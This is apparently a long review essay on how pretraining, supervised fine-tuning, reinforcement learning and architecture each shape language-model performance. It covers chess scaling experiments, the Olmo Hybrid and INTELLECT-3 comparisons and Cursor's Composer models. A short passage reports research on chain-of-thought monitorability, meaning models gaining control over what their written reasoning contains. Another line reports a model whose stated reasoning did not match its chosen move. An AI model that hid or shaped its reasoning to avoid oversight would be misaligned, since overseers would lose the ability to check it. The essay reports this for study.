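Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10^20 arithmetic operations. When C equals C_ref, the second term is zero and the score depends only on the loss.

Models with lower loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and this relationship grew stronger as training continued. The rank correlation between loss and score rose in size from 0.93 at 10^16 operations to 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly predicted their ranking by score. Loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than scores just before it. Perhaps SFT leaves some models better than others at using what they have learned to produce a valid solution, and reinforcement learning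 reduces these differences.

That may also help explain why a model's score after SFT can be a poor guide to its performance after reinforcement learning, though other measurements taken after SFT seem to help predict it. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) varied the SFT data for a 7B model that learned chess. They report that several measures taken after SFT, including how often the model hallucinated and how well it reasoned, predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Training the model to name the best move directly gave the best results, but its written reasoning after reinforcement learning often didn't match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave comparable results, with reasoning that did match.

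The slope depended mainly on the amount of pretraining text. It correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the token count, so going from 2 to 20 billion tokens raised the slope about as much as going from 200 million to 2 billion. Larger models also improved slightly faster for the same amount of text.

Part of the gain during reinforcement learning can be due to pretraining. Suppose two models have the same score when reinforcement learning begins, but the first was pretrained for longer and, as a result, gains 6 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, while the second gains 4. After a hundredfold increase, the first has gained 12 points and the second 8, so 4 of the first model's 12 points depended on the extra pretraining.

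Some of the difference in slope may arise because pass@1 scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model near either end tends to gain fewer points from the same underlying improvement than a model in the middle. Shen and colleagues saw this on easy puzzles, where the stronger models' slopes flattened as their scores approached the maximum. They therefore describe the formula as a local trend for benchmarks that the models have not yet saturated.

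### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start reinforcement learning. For each chess model and budget, Shen and colleagues compared the results of switching at different checkpoints and spending the rest on reinforcement learning.

At small compute budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining. Switching to reinforcement learning earlier left more compute for it, but not enough to make up for the weaker starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the 20M-parameter model. When the researchers used their formula to simulate many more budgets, choosing the best model size for each, the share rose from about 20% with a 50M model to 28% with a 680M model.

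These shares apply to pass@1. Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 much less, which stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, so further pretraining was often the better way to improve it. Yue and colleagues had found a similar result in language models.

The percentages themselves are unlikely to carry over to commercial training. They are based on counts of arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations can take much longer in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate its own attempts. A company can also run reinforcement learning many times on one pretrained model, which may partly explain why post-training, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, uses far more of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute than pretraining does.

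Experiments on ordinary text also find diminishing returns. For EvoLM (2025), Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 language models with 1B or 4B parameters and varied pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. The benefits of post-training levelled off as pretraining and reinforcement learning grew. Shen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each additional batch of text lowers the loss by less than the one before, and the score after reinforcement learning follows the loss, so it also rises more slowly. This explanation is simpler than supposing that heavy pretraining interferes with later training.

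Reinforcement learning can also start before pretraining ends, an approach that Bansal, Mohri and colleagues study in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). Starting too early may not help much, since reinforcement learning from weakly pretrained checkpoints brought little improvement in the chess experiments. But Shen and colleagues tested only a single switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They suggest that alternating between the two might work better, with more pretraining wherever reinforcement learning has started to reinforce mistakes.

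### Easy and hard puzzles

Chess positions have few enough legal moves that the researchers could calculate a probability for each one. To look more closely at what reinforcement learning changes, they averaged these probabilities over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle and compared the models before and after it.

They first tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the model's existing preferences. If so, the new probabilities should equal the old ones raised to a fixed power and rescaled to add up to 100%, much as in Karan and Du's sampling method. On average, the probabilities became sharper as training continued, but no single power described all positions well.

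The effect of reinforcement learning on the model's move probabilities depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three and became more likely. On harder puzzles, reinforcement learning more often raised the correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%. But it also more often left the correct move outside the top three and strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred. The model therefore became more likely to solve some puzzles and less likely to solve others, which helps explain why pass@1 could rise without much change in pass@16.

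Shen and colleagues call the lifted moves "nearly absent" beforehand, but the 5% limit is generous. A model that gives a move a 4% chance will play it at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so by the standard of pass@k, finding that move is hardly a new ability. But a puzzle that requires three such moves in a row would be solved only about once in 15,600 attempts. The categories describe single positions, so they can't show how many complete solutions went from practically impossible to likely.

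After reinforcement learning, the reasoning traces of a 20M and a 50M model contained better moves for both sides and more alternatives, and the models more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead, though, and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. The training seems to have improved the choice among immediate moves more than long-range planning.

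### The same test in mathematics

To see whether the pattern held for ordinary language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints, the first after 10 billion tokens, and gave each one the same SFT and then reinforcement learning on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after this training, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

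This experiment is the study's best evidence that the link between loss and reward isn't specific to chess. But all the checkpoints came from one training run of one model, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from that of more text. It also doesn't vary model size. Cursor later looked for the same link in its own coding models.

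### Tasks at the edge of what a model can do

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied the content of the training text, whereas the chess study varied the amount. Working at Carnegie Mellon University, they built synthetic reasoning tasks so that they could control which problems they used in pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning.

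They found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only when its tasks lay at the edge of what the model could already do. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent:

| Steps in the problem | pass@1 | pass@128 | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 100% | 96% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 77% | 9% |
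| 40 | 0.01% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Five-step problems provide plenty of training signal, but the model can already solve all of them within 128 attempts, so training on them can only make it more reliable. Forty-step problems leave the most room for new ability, but only one group of attempts in about 940 contains a success. The model occasionally solves 20-step problems, which still leave some room for new ability.

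A similar condition applies to unfamiliar subject matter. For example, a model may have learned a type of calculation from pretraining text in which it appeared mostly in stories about shopping and rarely in ones about chemistry. Zhang, Neubig and Yue report that reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a rare setting if pretraining had included a small amount of text about that setting. Without that minimum, reinforcement learning failed, presumably because the model's attempts there earned no reward.

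Work on general-purpose models also suggests that gains from reinforcement learning depend on pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes attempts to teach such models chess through reinforcement learning. The models gained only limited strategic ability, which the researchers attributed to the models' poor understanding of chess from pretraining. Shen and colleagues' models were far smaller but were pretrained only on chess games.

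Mid-training can fill gaps left by pretraining. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest tasks outside the pretraining range, using the same total compute. Mid-training probably helped for the same reasons that distillation beat reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B.

### The saturating curve

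The straight line in the chess study can't continue forever, because no model can score more than 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, instead fit an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after using compute C for reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the initial pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is, and so how efficiently the run turns compute into gains once the pass rate starts to rise.

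A run might start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60% and reach the halfway point between them at 10,000 GPU-hours. If B is 1, it scores 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. Going from a tenth of the total gain to nine tenths requires 81 times as much compute. If B is 2, the same progress requires only nine times as much, but the ceiling is still 60%.

The distinction matters when comparing training methods, because a method with a high B or a low C_mid can look better in a short test but end up worse than one with a higher A. Khatri and colleagues wanted to identify such cases from runs that used less compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, reports that their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The resulting recipe, ScaleRL, builds on GRPO and combines existing techniques.

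The survey describes model size as the most influential of the four factors scaled up. A large mixture-of-experts model surpassed an 8B conventional model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This agrees with the chess study's finding that a run's results depend heavily on the starting model. But the two models also had different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

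A ceiling estimated from a short run can be badly wrong. Compare the run above, with B at 1, to a second run that also starts at 20% but has a ceiling of 100% and a halfway point of 20,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, their scores are 23.6% and 23.8%, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. After 100,000 GPU-hours, they are 56% and 87%. Khatri and colleagues start most of their fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours, which excludes the unsteady beginning, but estimating the ceiling, A, depends on the later part of the curve.

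This is why Shen and colleagues used a straight line. Only their 20M chess runs went far enough to estimate a ceiling, and in those runs a lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher ceiling. For the other sizes, it is unclear whether more pretraining raised the ceiling or only helped the model approach it sooner, because either would make the early part of the curve steeper.

Cheng and colleagues found that both formulas fit the observed part of a run almost perfectly. In mathematics, both also gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning tasks varied more because training was noisier. A twofold extrapolation is small when developers increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold or more between models.

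The ceiling, A, is also specific to the training setup. Khatri and colleagues measured it on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it doesn't describe what the model could achieve with other tasks, better environments or more mid-training. A run may level off because of the limits of its task set rather than those of the model.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest chess model has about 1B parameters, less than 1/600 as many as DeepSeek-R1. Chess also has exact answers and requires little knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues caution against using their fitted numbers to predict results for language models, and the trends may change at larger scale. The dependence of reinforcement learning on pretraining still seems likely to carry over, since it appeared in chess, synthetic problems and mathematics. GRPO's need for occasional successes is also a reason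 to expect it at any model size.

Frontier developers publish little that could test this, but in November 2026 OpenAI released loss figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods are only "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that.

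The slow period is a problem for a strong version of Pachocki's view. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. It concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is probably right about the main source of the gains, but "almost entirely" is harder to defend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer during this period, which may have distorted the comparison, and the test text was a small sample from OpenAI's own code. In the chess experiments, two models with equal loss could also improve at different rates, depending on how much text each had read.

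Open-weight models allow a rougher estimate across many developers. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov uses an index of many benchmarks to compare reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. Their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so around half of the progress would have happened without improvement in perplexity. That half may come from better SFT data, distillation and longer reasoning as well as reinforcement learning, and Ivanov cautions that the figure may not hold for closed models.

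In the OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied whether people will still be able to supervise models by reading their written reasoning. They measured how two abilities change across training stages: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning first, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Lower base-model perplexity and some changes in architecture improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase the second.

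draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models built on lower-perplexity bases do better without written steps. This is a correlation across finished models, and a developer that improves its pretraining often improves other things at the same time. Still, it suggests a limit to the lesson of R1-Zero, whose accuracy in mathematics rose along with the length of its answers. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make much better use of thousands of written tokens, while how much it can work out without them seems to depend more on its pretraining and architecture.

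## Olmo and INTELLECT-3: changing the architecture or the pipeline alone

Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of architecture with the effects of everything else their developers changed. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, has come closer to isolating the effect of architecture. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B-parameter models, along with the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage. In March 2026 it released Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that has different attention layers but otherwise follows Olmo 3's recipe closely.

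### A fixed-size memory in place of attention

In an attention layer, each token looks up information directly from earlier tokens, so the model has to keep a record of every token it may need again. In Olmo 3, three of every four layers look back over at most 4,096 tokens, and the fourth can look back over the whole text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, kept the fourth layer and replaced the other three with Gated DeltaNet layers. These keep a summary of fixed size and revise it after every token:

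S_t = α · S_{t−1} · (I − 2β · k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

S is the summary, a table of numbers. The vector k works like an address, and v is the content to store there. For each token, the layer computes new values of α and β, both between 0 and 1. A small α makes everything stored so far fade. The update also multiplies the old content at address k by 1 − 2β, so the layer keeps that content when β is near 0, erases it when β is 0.5, and reverses its sign when β is near 1. Reversing the sign helps the layer follow something that switches back and forth.

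The summary takes up about 1 MiB per layer regardless of text length, while a full attention layer like those in Olmo 3 7B needs 512 MiB for 32,000 tokens. But a fixed-size summary has to lose details. Recurrent layers are good at tracking a changing state and poor at retrieving one exact item from a long list, and attention has the opposite strengths. Merrill and colleagues trained small models on a task that needs both, in which a program moves pointers and then uses them to look up a value. Models with only one kind of layer got worse as the programs grew longer, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect.

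### More from each training token

The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. The savings in compute were the same. As compute-equivalent gains, these are about 1.5 (1/0.65) and 2.0 (1/0.51), so the value of the new architecture depends on which measure one picks. (Microsoft AI also measured gains from architecture while developing its MAI-Thinking-1 model.)

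The two large runs differed in data, learning-rate schedule and size. Olmo Hybrid used a newer data mix that Ai2 had prepared for the 32B Olmo 3, and it had slightly more parameters (7.0B against 6.8B). An early trial with the old data showed similar trends, but only near the start of training.

Smaller experiments give better evidence that the architecture itself helped. Merrill and colleagues trained both designs at seven sizes from 60M to 1B parameters, on identical data, and fitted the loss with a standard formula:

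L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent is so small, a 12% lower B means the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens to bring the last term down to the same value. The researchers' own projections, from a fit that let the exponents vary, range from 1.3 times fewer tokens at 1B parameters to 1.9 times at 70B. The 70B figure is an extrapolation far beyond the models they trained. At 10^22 operations, the confidence interval for the difference in loss still includes zero.

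They argue that the hybrid learns faster because it can represent more kinds of computation, and so can learn more of the small tasks contained in ordinary text. But the models learned from ordinary text about equally well without the sign reversal, even though the layers did much worse on the artificial state-tracking tasks, which counts against this explanation. The benefit also depends on the type of recurrent layer. At 1B parameters, a hybrid built with Mamba2, another popular design, did worse than the plain transformer.

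Even a doubling of efficiency can be small next to the effect of better data. On a group of mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid scored 27.0 after pretraining and Olmo 3 scored 23.3. Mid-training then raised them to 61.2 and 59.8. Olmo 3's mid-training used only 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as pretraining, but it added almost ten times as many points as the change of architecture had. (The hybrid had two mid-training runs on different data, which the researchers merged, so its small remaining lead may not come from architecture at all.)

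The hybrid's largest advantage was on long texts. On RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in them, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. However, the researchers had also changed how the model handles token positions. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so at most six of the 14 points come from the new layers. The hybrid also had twice as much long-text training as Olmo 3, which may account for some of those six.

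### What survived post-training

Merrill and colleagues then applied most of Olmo 3's post-training to the hybrid: SFT on long reasoning, a second round of SFT on direct answers without reasoning, and DPO. Each cell gives Olmo 3's score, then the hybrid's.

| Benchmark | Reasoning SFT | Direct-answer SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 / 80.5 | 67.1 / 71.9 | 69.1 / 73.6 |
| AlpacaEval (AI judge) | 43.9 / 49.0 | 21.8 / 25.6 | 43.3 / 56.3 |
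| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 / 65.5 | 20.0 / 21.3 | 18.8 / 22.0 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 / 84.6 | 51.0 / 47.3 | 69.3 / 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 69.6 / 66.2 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 23.5 / 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 57.6 / 55.2 | 7.2 / 8.8 | 20.4 / 10.2 |

The hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge through all three stages, at about five points on MMLU. In mathematics, it went from a small lead as a base model to a deficit. Both models entered the DPO stage with the same AIME 2024 score and trained on the same preference pairs, but Olmo 3 gained 17 points and the hybrid gained three.

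Ai2 had developed the post-training data for Olmo 3, so the comparison doesn't establish that the hybrid is worse at reasoning. Merrill and colleagues expect that adapting the data to the hybrid would help. They point to other studies in which the strongest teacher did not produce the best student, possibly because the right teacher depends on the base model. Keeping the pipeline fixed makes the comparison cleaner but favors the model it was developed for.

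Some of the hybrid's deficit in long reasoning may come from the software used to run it. Its scores dropped sharply unless the engineers switched off two common optimisations when generating text. They suspect that one of these introduces tiny numerical differences, which build up as the recurrent layers update their summary thousands of times.

The published comparison stops before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether RLVR would have closed the gap. The architecture could also affect how much reinforcement learning a developer can run, because the hybrid stores less data for each rollout and so needs fewer GPUs for the same work. For a run of 1.7 million rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues project 73,800 GPU-hours of text generation with Olmo 3 and 58,900 with the hybrid, even with the slower, more stable settings.

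### What each stage added to Olmo 3

Olmo 3's checkpoints allow a different comparison, between points in post-training that share the same architecture and pretrained weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two versions of the 32B model: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The team first ended Think's reinforcement learning after 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300.

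| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL, 750 steps | Think: RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
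| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

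Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found a typical standard deviation of 0.5 points on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on GPQA. The 0.8 points that Think gained on AIME 2024 in its first 750 steps could easily be noise, as could most of its movement on GPQA. These standard deviations also don't include the variation from training the model again.

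The Think model had reached most of its final mathematics score by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the reasoning in its approximately 2.25 million SFT examples, so this stage was largely distillation.

**DPO.** Further fine-tuning a 7B development model on answers from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. Using the same answers for DPO, each paired with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning did harm because the answers were worse than the examples the model had already seen. DPO instead trains on the difference between two answers. Since both came from the same family of models, they probably differed more in the quality of the reasoning than in style.

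DPO also raised pass@k on the AIME exams for every k up to 32, so it did more than make the model's common solutions more frequent and its rare ones rarer. But 32 attempts are too few to show that the earlier model could not have found the new solutions with more attempts.

The largest gain in Think's long reinforcement learning run was on IFBench, where it scored 34 points higher than the DPO model. Nearly 30% of the training prompts contained precise instructions that a program could check. This is close to what IFBench tests, although the researchers kept the benchmark's own test constraints out of training. Mathematics scores improved more slowly and were still rising when the researchers ran out of compute. On AlpacaEval 2, the model lost everything it had gained from DPO.

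Ettinger and colleagues found that training only on precise instructions made this kind of loss worse. Training on a mixture of tasks gave lower training rewards in each area than training on that area alone, but equal or better benchmark results. They think the mixture discouraged the model from over-optimising any single reward.

The extra 1,550 steps took 21 days on 224 GPUs, roughly 12% of the GPU time for the main pretraining run.

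In the last stage, reinforcement learning added 33 points to Instruct's AIME 2024 score, whereas Think gained less than five in 2,300 steps. Part of Instruct's gain may have come from recovering an ability that SFT had suppressed, rather than from learning more mathematics. In the 7B version, the AIME 2024 score was 69.6 after SFT on long reasoning and fell to 6.7 after SFT on direct answers, probably because the model had stopped writing out the steps it needed, not because it had forgotten that much mathematics. The 32B version, which made the 33-point gain, may have gone through the same change.

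The order of the stages affects how much credit each one gets as well. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B Think model, again using the average of ten benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

RLVR added 1.8 points directly after SFT but only 1.4 after DPO, so the gains from DPO and RLVR overlap slightly. Using both still gave the best result. On GPQA, RLVR lowered the score by three points when it followed SFT and raised it by nearly two when it followed DPO, though these are single evaluations on a noisy benchmark. Each stage also used different prompts, so none of these gains can be attributed to the algorithm alone.

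### INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air

The Olmo checkpoints show one pipeline at different points. Two complete pipelines have to start from the same weights to be comparable. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues state in *INTELLECT-3* that the company Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 and the post-trained GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese developer Z.ai both started from the GLM-4.5-Air base model. This base is a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion for each token.

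Prime Intellect began with SFT on about six million examples of mathematics, programming, science, tool use and conversation. The reasoning in these examples came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. The datasets add up to 217 billion tokens, but the published training curve covers only about 1,400 steps of 33 million tokens each, or about 46 billion in total. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to distill R1. A second, shorter round of SFT taught the model to use tools in long tasks.

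For reinforcement learning, the company used six kinds of environment:

- **Mathematics:** 21,200 problems. A program checked each answer, and a small language model looked again at those it had marked wrong, because the program rejected a noticeable share of correct answers.
- **Programming:** 8,600 problems with up to 15 tests each. If the system running the tests failed, the rollout did not count.
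- **Science:** 29,300 questions in subjects such as physics, chemistry and biology.
- **Logic:** 11,600 puzzles of 29 types, including Sudoku and Minesweeper.
- **Web research:** 2,200 questions that require several searches.
- **Software engineering:** real issues from GitHub projects, with up to 200 turns to fix each one and the project's own tests as the checker.

Each step used 256 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. The engineers sorted tasks by how often the model solved them, stopped using those it always solved, and discarded groups in which every rollout had the same result. Of the 480 GPUs, 352 generated rollouts and 128 updated the weights.

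The system loaded new weights while the model was still writing rollouts, to avoid waiting for the longest ones. A step took about 25 minutes, and would have taken more than twice as long without these mid-rollout updates. A single rollout could contain text from several versions of the model, and the system discarded any that spanned more than eight. The training update also ignored tokens whose probabilities differed too much between the generating and training software, because this mismatch could crash a run after several days.

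Senghaas and colleagues tested the finished models with the same questions and scoring code. GLM-4.5, Z.ai's larger model, has about three times as many parameters as INTELLECT-3.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | Difference | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | +6.2 | 85.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | +6.0 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | +7.8 | 64.5 |
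| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | +1.1 | 77.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | +1.3 | 14.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 81.9 | 73.9 | +8.0 | 83.5 |

(The MMLU-Pro score for GLM-4.5 comes from an outside index.)

A different pipeline was enough to put the smaller model ahead of GLM-4.5 in mathematics and programming. The larger model kept its lead on the three benchmarks that demand more knowledge. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of 1.1 points there is about two questions. The gap on MMLU-Pro is measured on 12,000 questions and can't be chance, but the grader accepts only a boxed letter, so some of the gap could come from formatting.

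Both SFT and reinforcement learning probably contributed to INTELLECT-3's lead over GLM-4.5-Air in mathematics and programming. During reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3's scores rose from roughly 86% to 91% on AIME 2024 and from 85% to 88% on AIME 2025, and moved between about 66% and 72% on LiveCodeBench. Even its lowest score on each benchmark was above GLM-4.5-Air's final one, which suggests that SFT alone had already put it ahead. The gains during reinforcement learning make up most of the final gap on AIME 2024 and roughly half of it on AIME 2025. All three scores were still trending upwards when the run ended.

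Both models have the same pretrained weights and architecture, which makes this a stronger comparison of pipelines than most. But Prime Intellect and Z.ai used different examples, tasks and amounts of training, and Senghaas and colleagues give no figures for Z.ai's data or compute. The result shows how much a change of pipeline can raise scores, but not which part of the pipeline was responsible. Both models had also been through a full round of post-training, so the six-point difference between them is far less than post-training as a whole contributed to either.

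The evaluation also has weaknesses. Prime Intellect tested Z.ai's model through Z.ai's online service with the settings Z.ai recommends. This is reasonable, but it meant Prime Intellect couldn't control the details of how the model ran. When the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS the same way, its answers through one provider were so short that they switched to another. Both AIME exams are also older than INTELLECT-3, and the paper describes no check for their problems in the SFT data.

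Senghaas and colleagues' results table has no test of software engineering or web research, although two of the six kinds of environment and most of the second round of SFT were meant to improve those abilities. They still describe the model as strong on "reasoning and agentic benchmarks".

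## Cursor Composer: more reinforcement learning on the same model, then a better base

Cursor, an American company, makes a code editor with a built-in agent that searches a project, edits its files and runs commands. It trains its Composer models almost entirely for software engineering, which Prime Intellect's results for INTELLECT-3 left out. Cursor released four versions between October 2025 and May 2026. The second differed from the first mainly in the amount of reinforcement learning, the third started from a different pretrained model, and the fourth kept that model but used many more tasks. The series is only a rough natural experiment, because Cursor never changed just one thing at a time.

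### Four versions of the model

Composer 1 came out on 29 October 2025. In a talk covered in AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, Cursor's Lee Robinson described it as a large mixture-of-experts model that learned to use about ten tools through reinforcement learning. For Composer 1.5, in February 2026, Cursor applied 20 times more reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, post-training used more compute than pretraining had.

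Composer 2 followed in March. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company switched to Kimi K2.5, trained it further, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token.

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the improvement to more training, 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new way of correcting individual mistakes. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's training at 85% of the model's total compute. If the other 15% is Moonshot's share, Cursor used five to six times as much compute on the model as Moonshot did.

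The table compares the versions on CursorBench, Cursor's own test of coding agents, and on two public benchmarks. SWE-bench Multilingual uses real bugs from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench uses command-line tasks. Most scores come from the technical report, for which all of these models were tested in Cursor's harness. Composer 2.5's scores on the public benchmarks are calculated from the gains over Composer 2 listed in Digital Applied (2026), and the CursorBench 3.1 scores come from a leaderboard that Cursor (2026) published in June.

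| Model | CursorBench 3.0 | CursorBench 3.1 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | – | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | – | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | – | 63.2 | 79.8 | 69.3 |

Composer 2.5 scores 63.2 on version 3.1 of the test, 11 points above Composer 2's 52.2. Composer 2's higher score of 61.3 comes from an earlier version and isn't directly comparable. For version 3.1, Cursor added problems on understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code, and changed how it graded some of the older tasks.

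The step from Composer 1 to 1.5 is the clearest example of what more reinforcement learning can do for a fixed pretrained model. It added 6.2 points on CursorBench, 9.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. However, Cursor changed more than the amount of training. Composer 1.5 also reasons in text before it acts, and Cursor trained it to summarise its own work when it runs out of context, so it can continue long tasks.

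In the chess experiments, scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. If the same holds here, 6.2 points for a factor of 20 is about 4.8 points for each tenfold increase. Reaching Composer 2's score with more reinforcement learning on the same model would then have taken nearly 4,000 times as much as Composer 1.5 received. This is only a rough illustration, because two models can't establish a trend, but it suggests why Cursor looked for a better base model.

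### The jump to Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 in Cursor's harness, slightly below Composer 1, and Cursor's own training raised that score by 25 points to 61.3. The new base may still have mattered, because the chess experiments showed that a better-pretrained model can gain more from the same reinforcement learning. Composer 1's base might have gained far less from Composer 2's training.

Separating the causes would take at least two more models: Kimi K2.5 with Composer 1.5's post-training, and the old base with Composer 2's. Cursor has not published results for either. Cursor also turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 through continued pretraining, a short round of SFT and reinforcement learning, and the technical report gives no CursorBench scores for the intermediate checkpoints.

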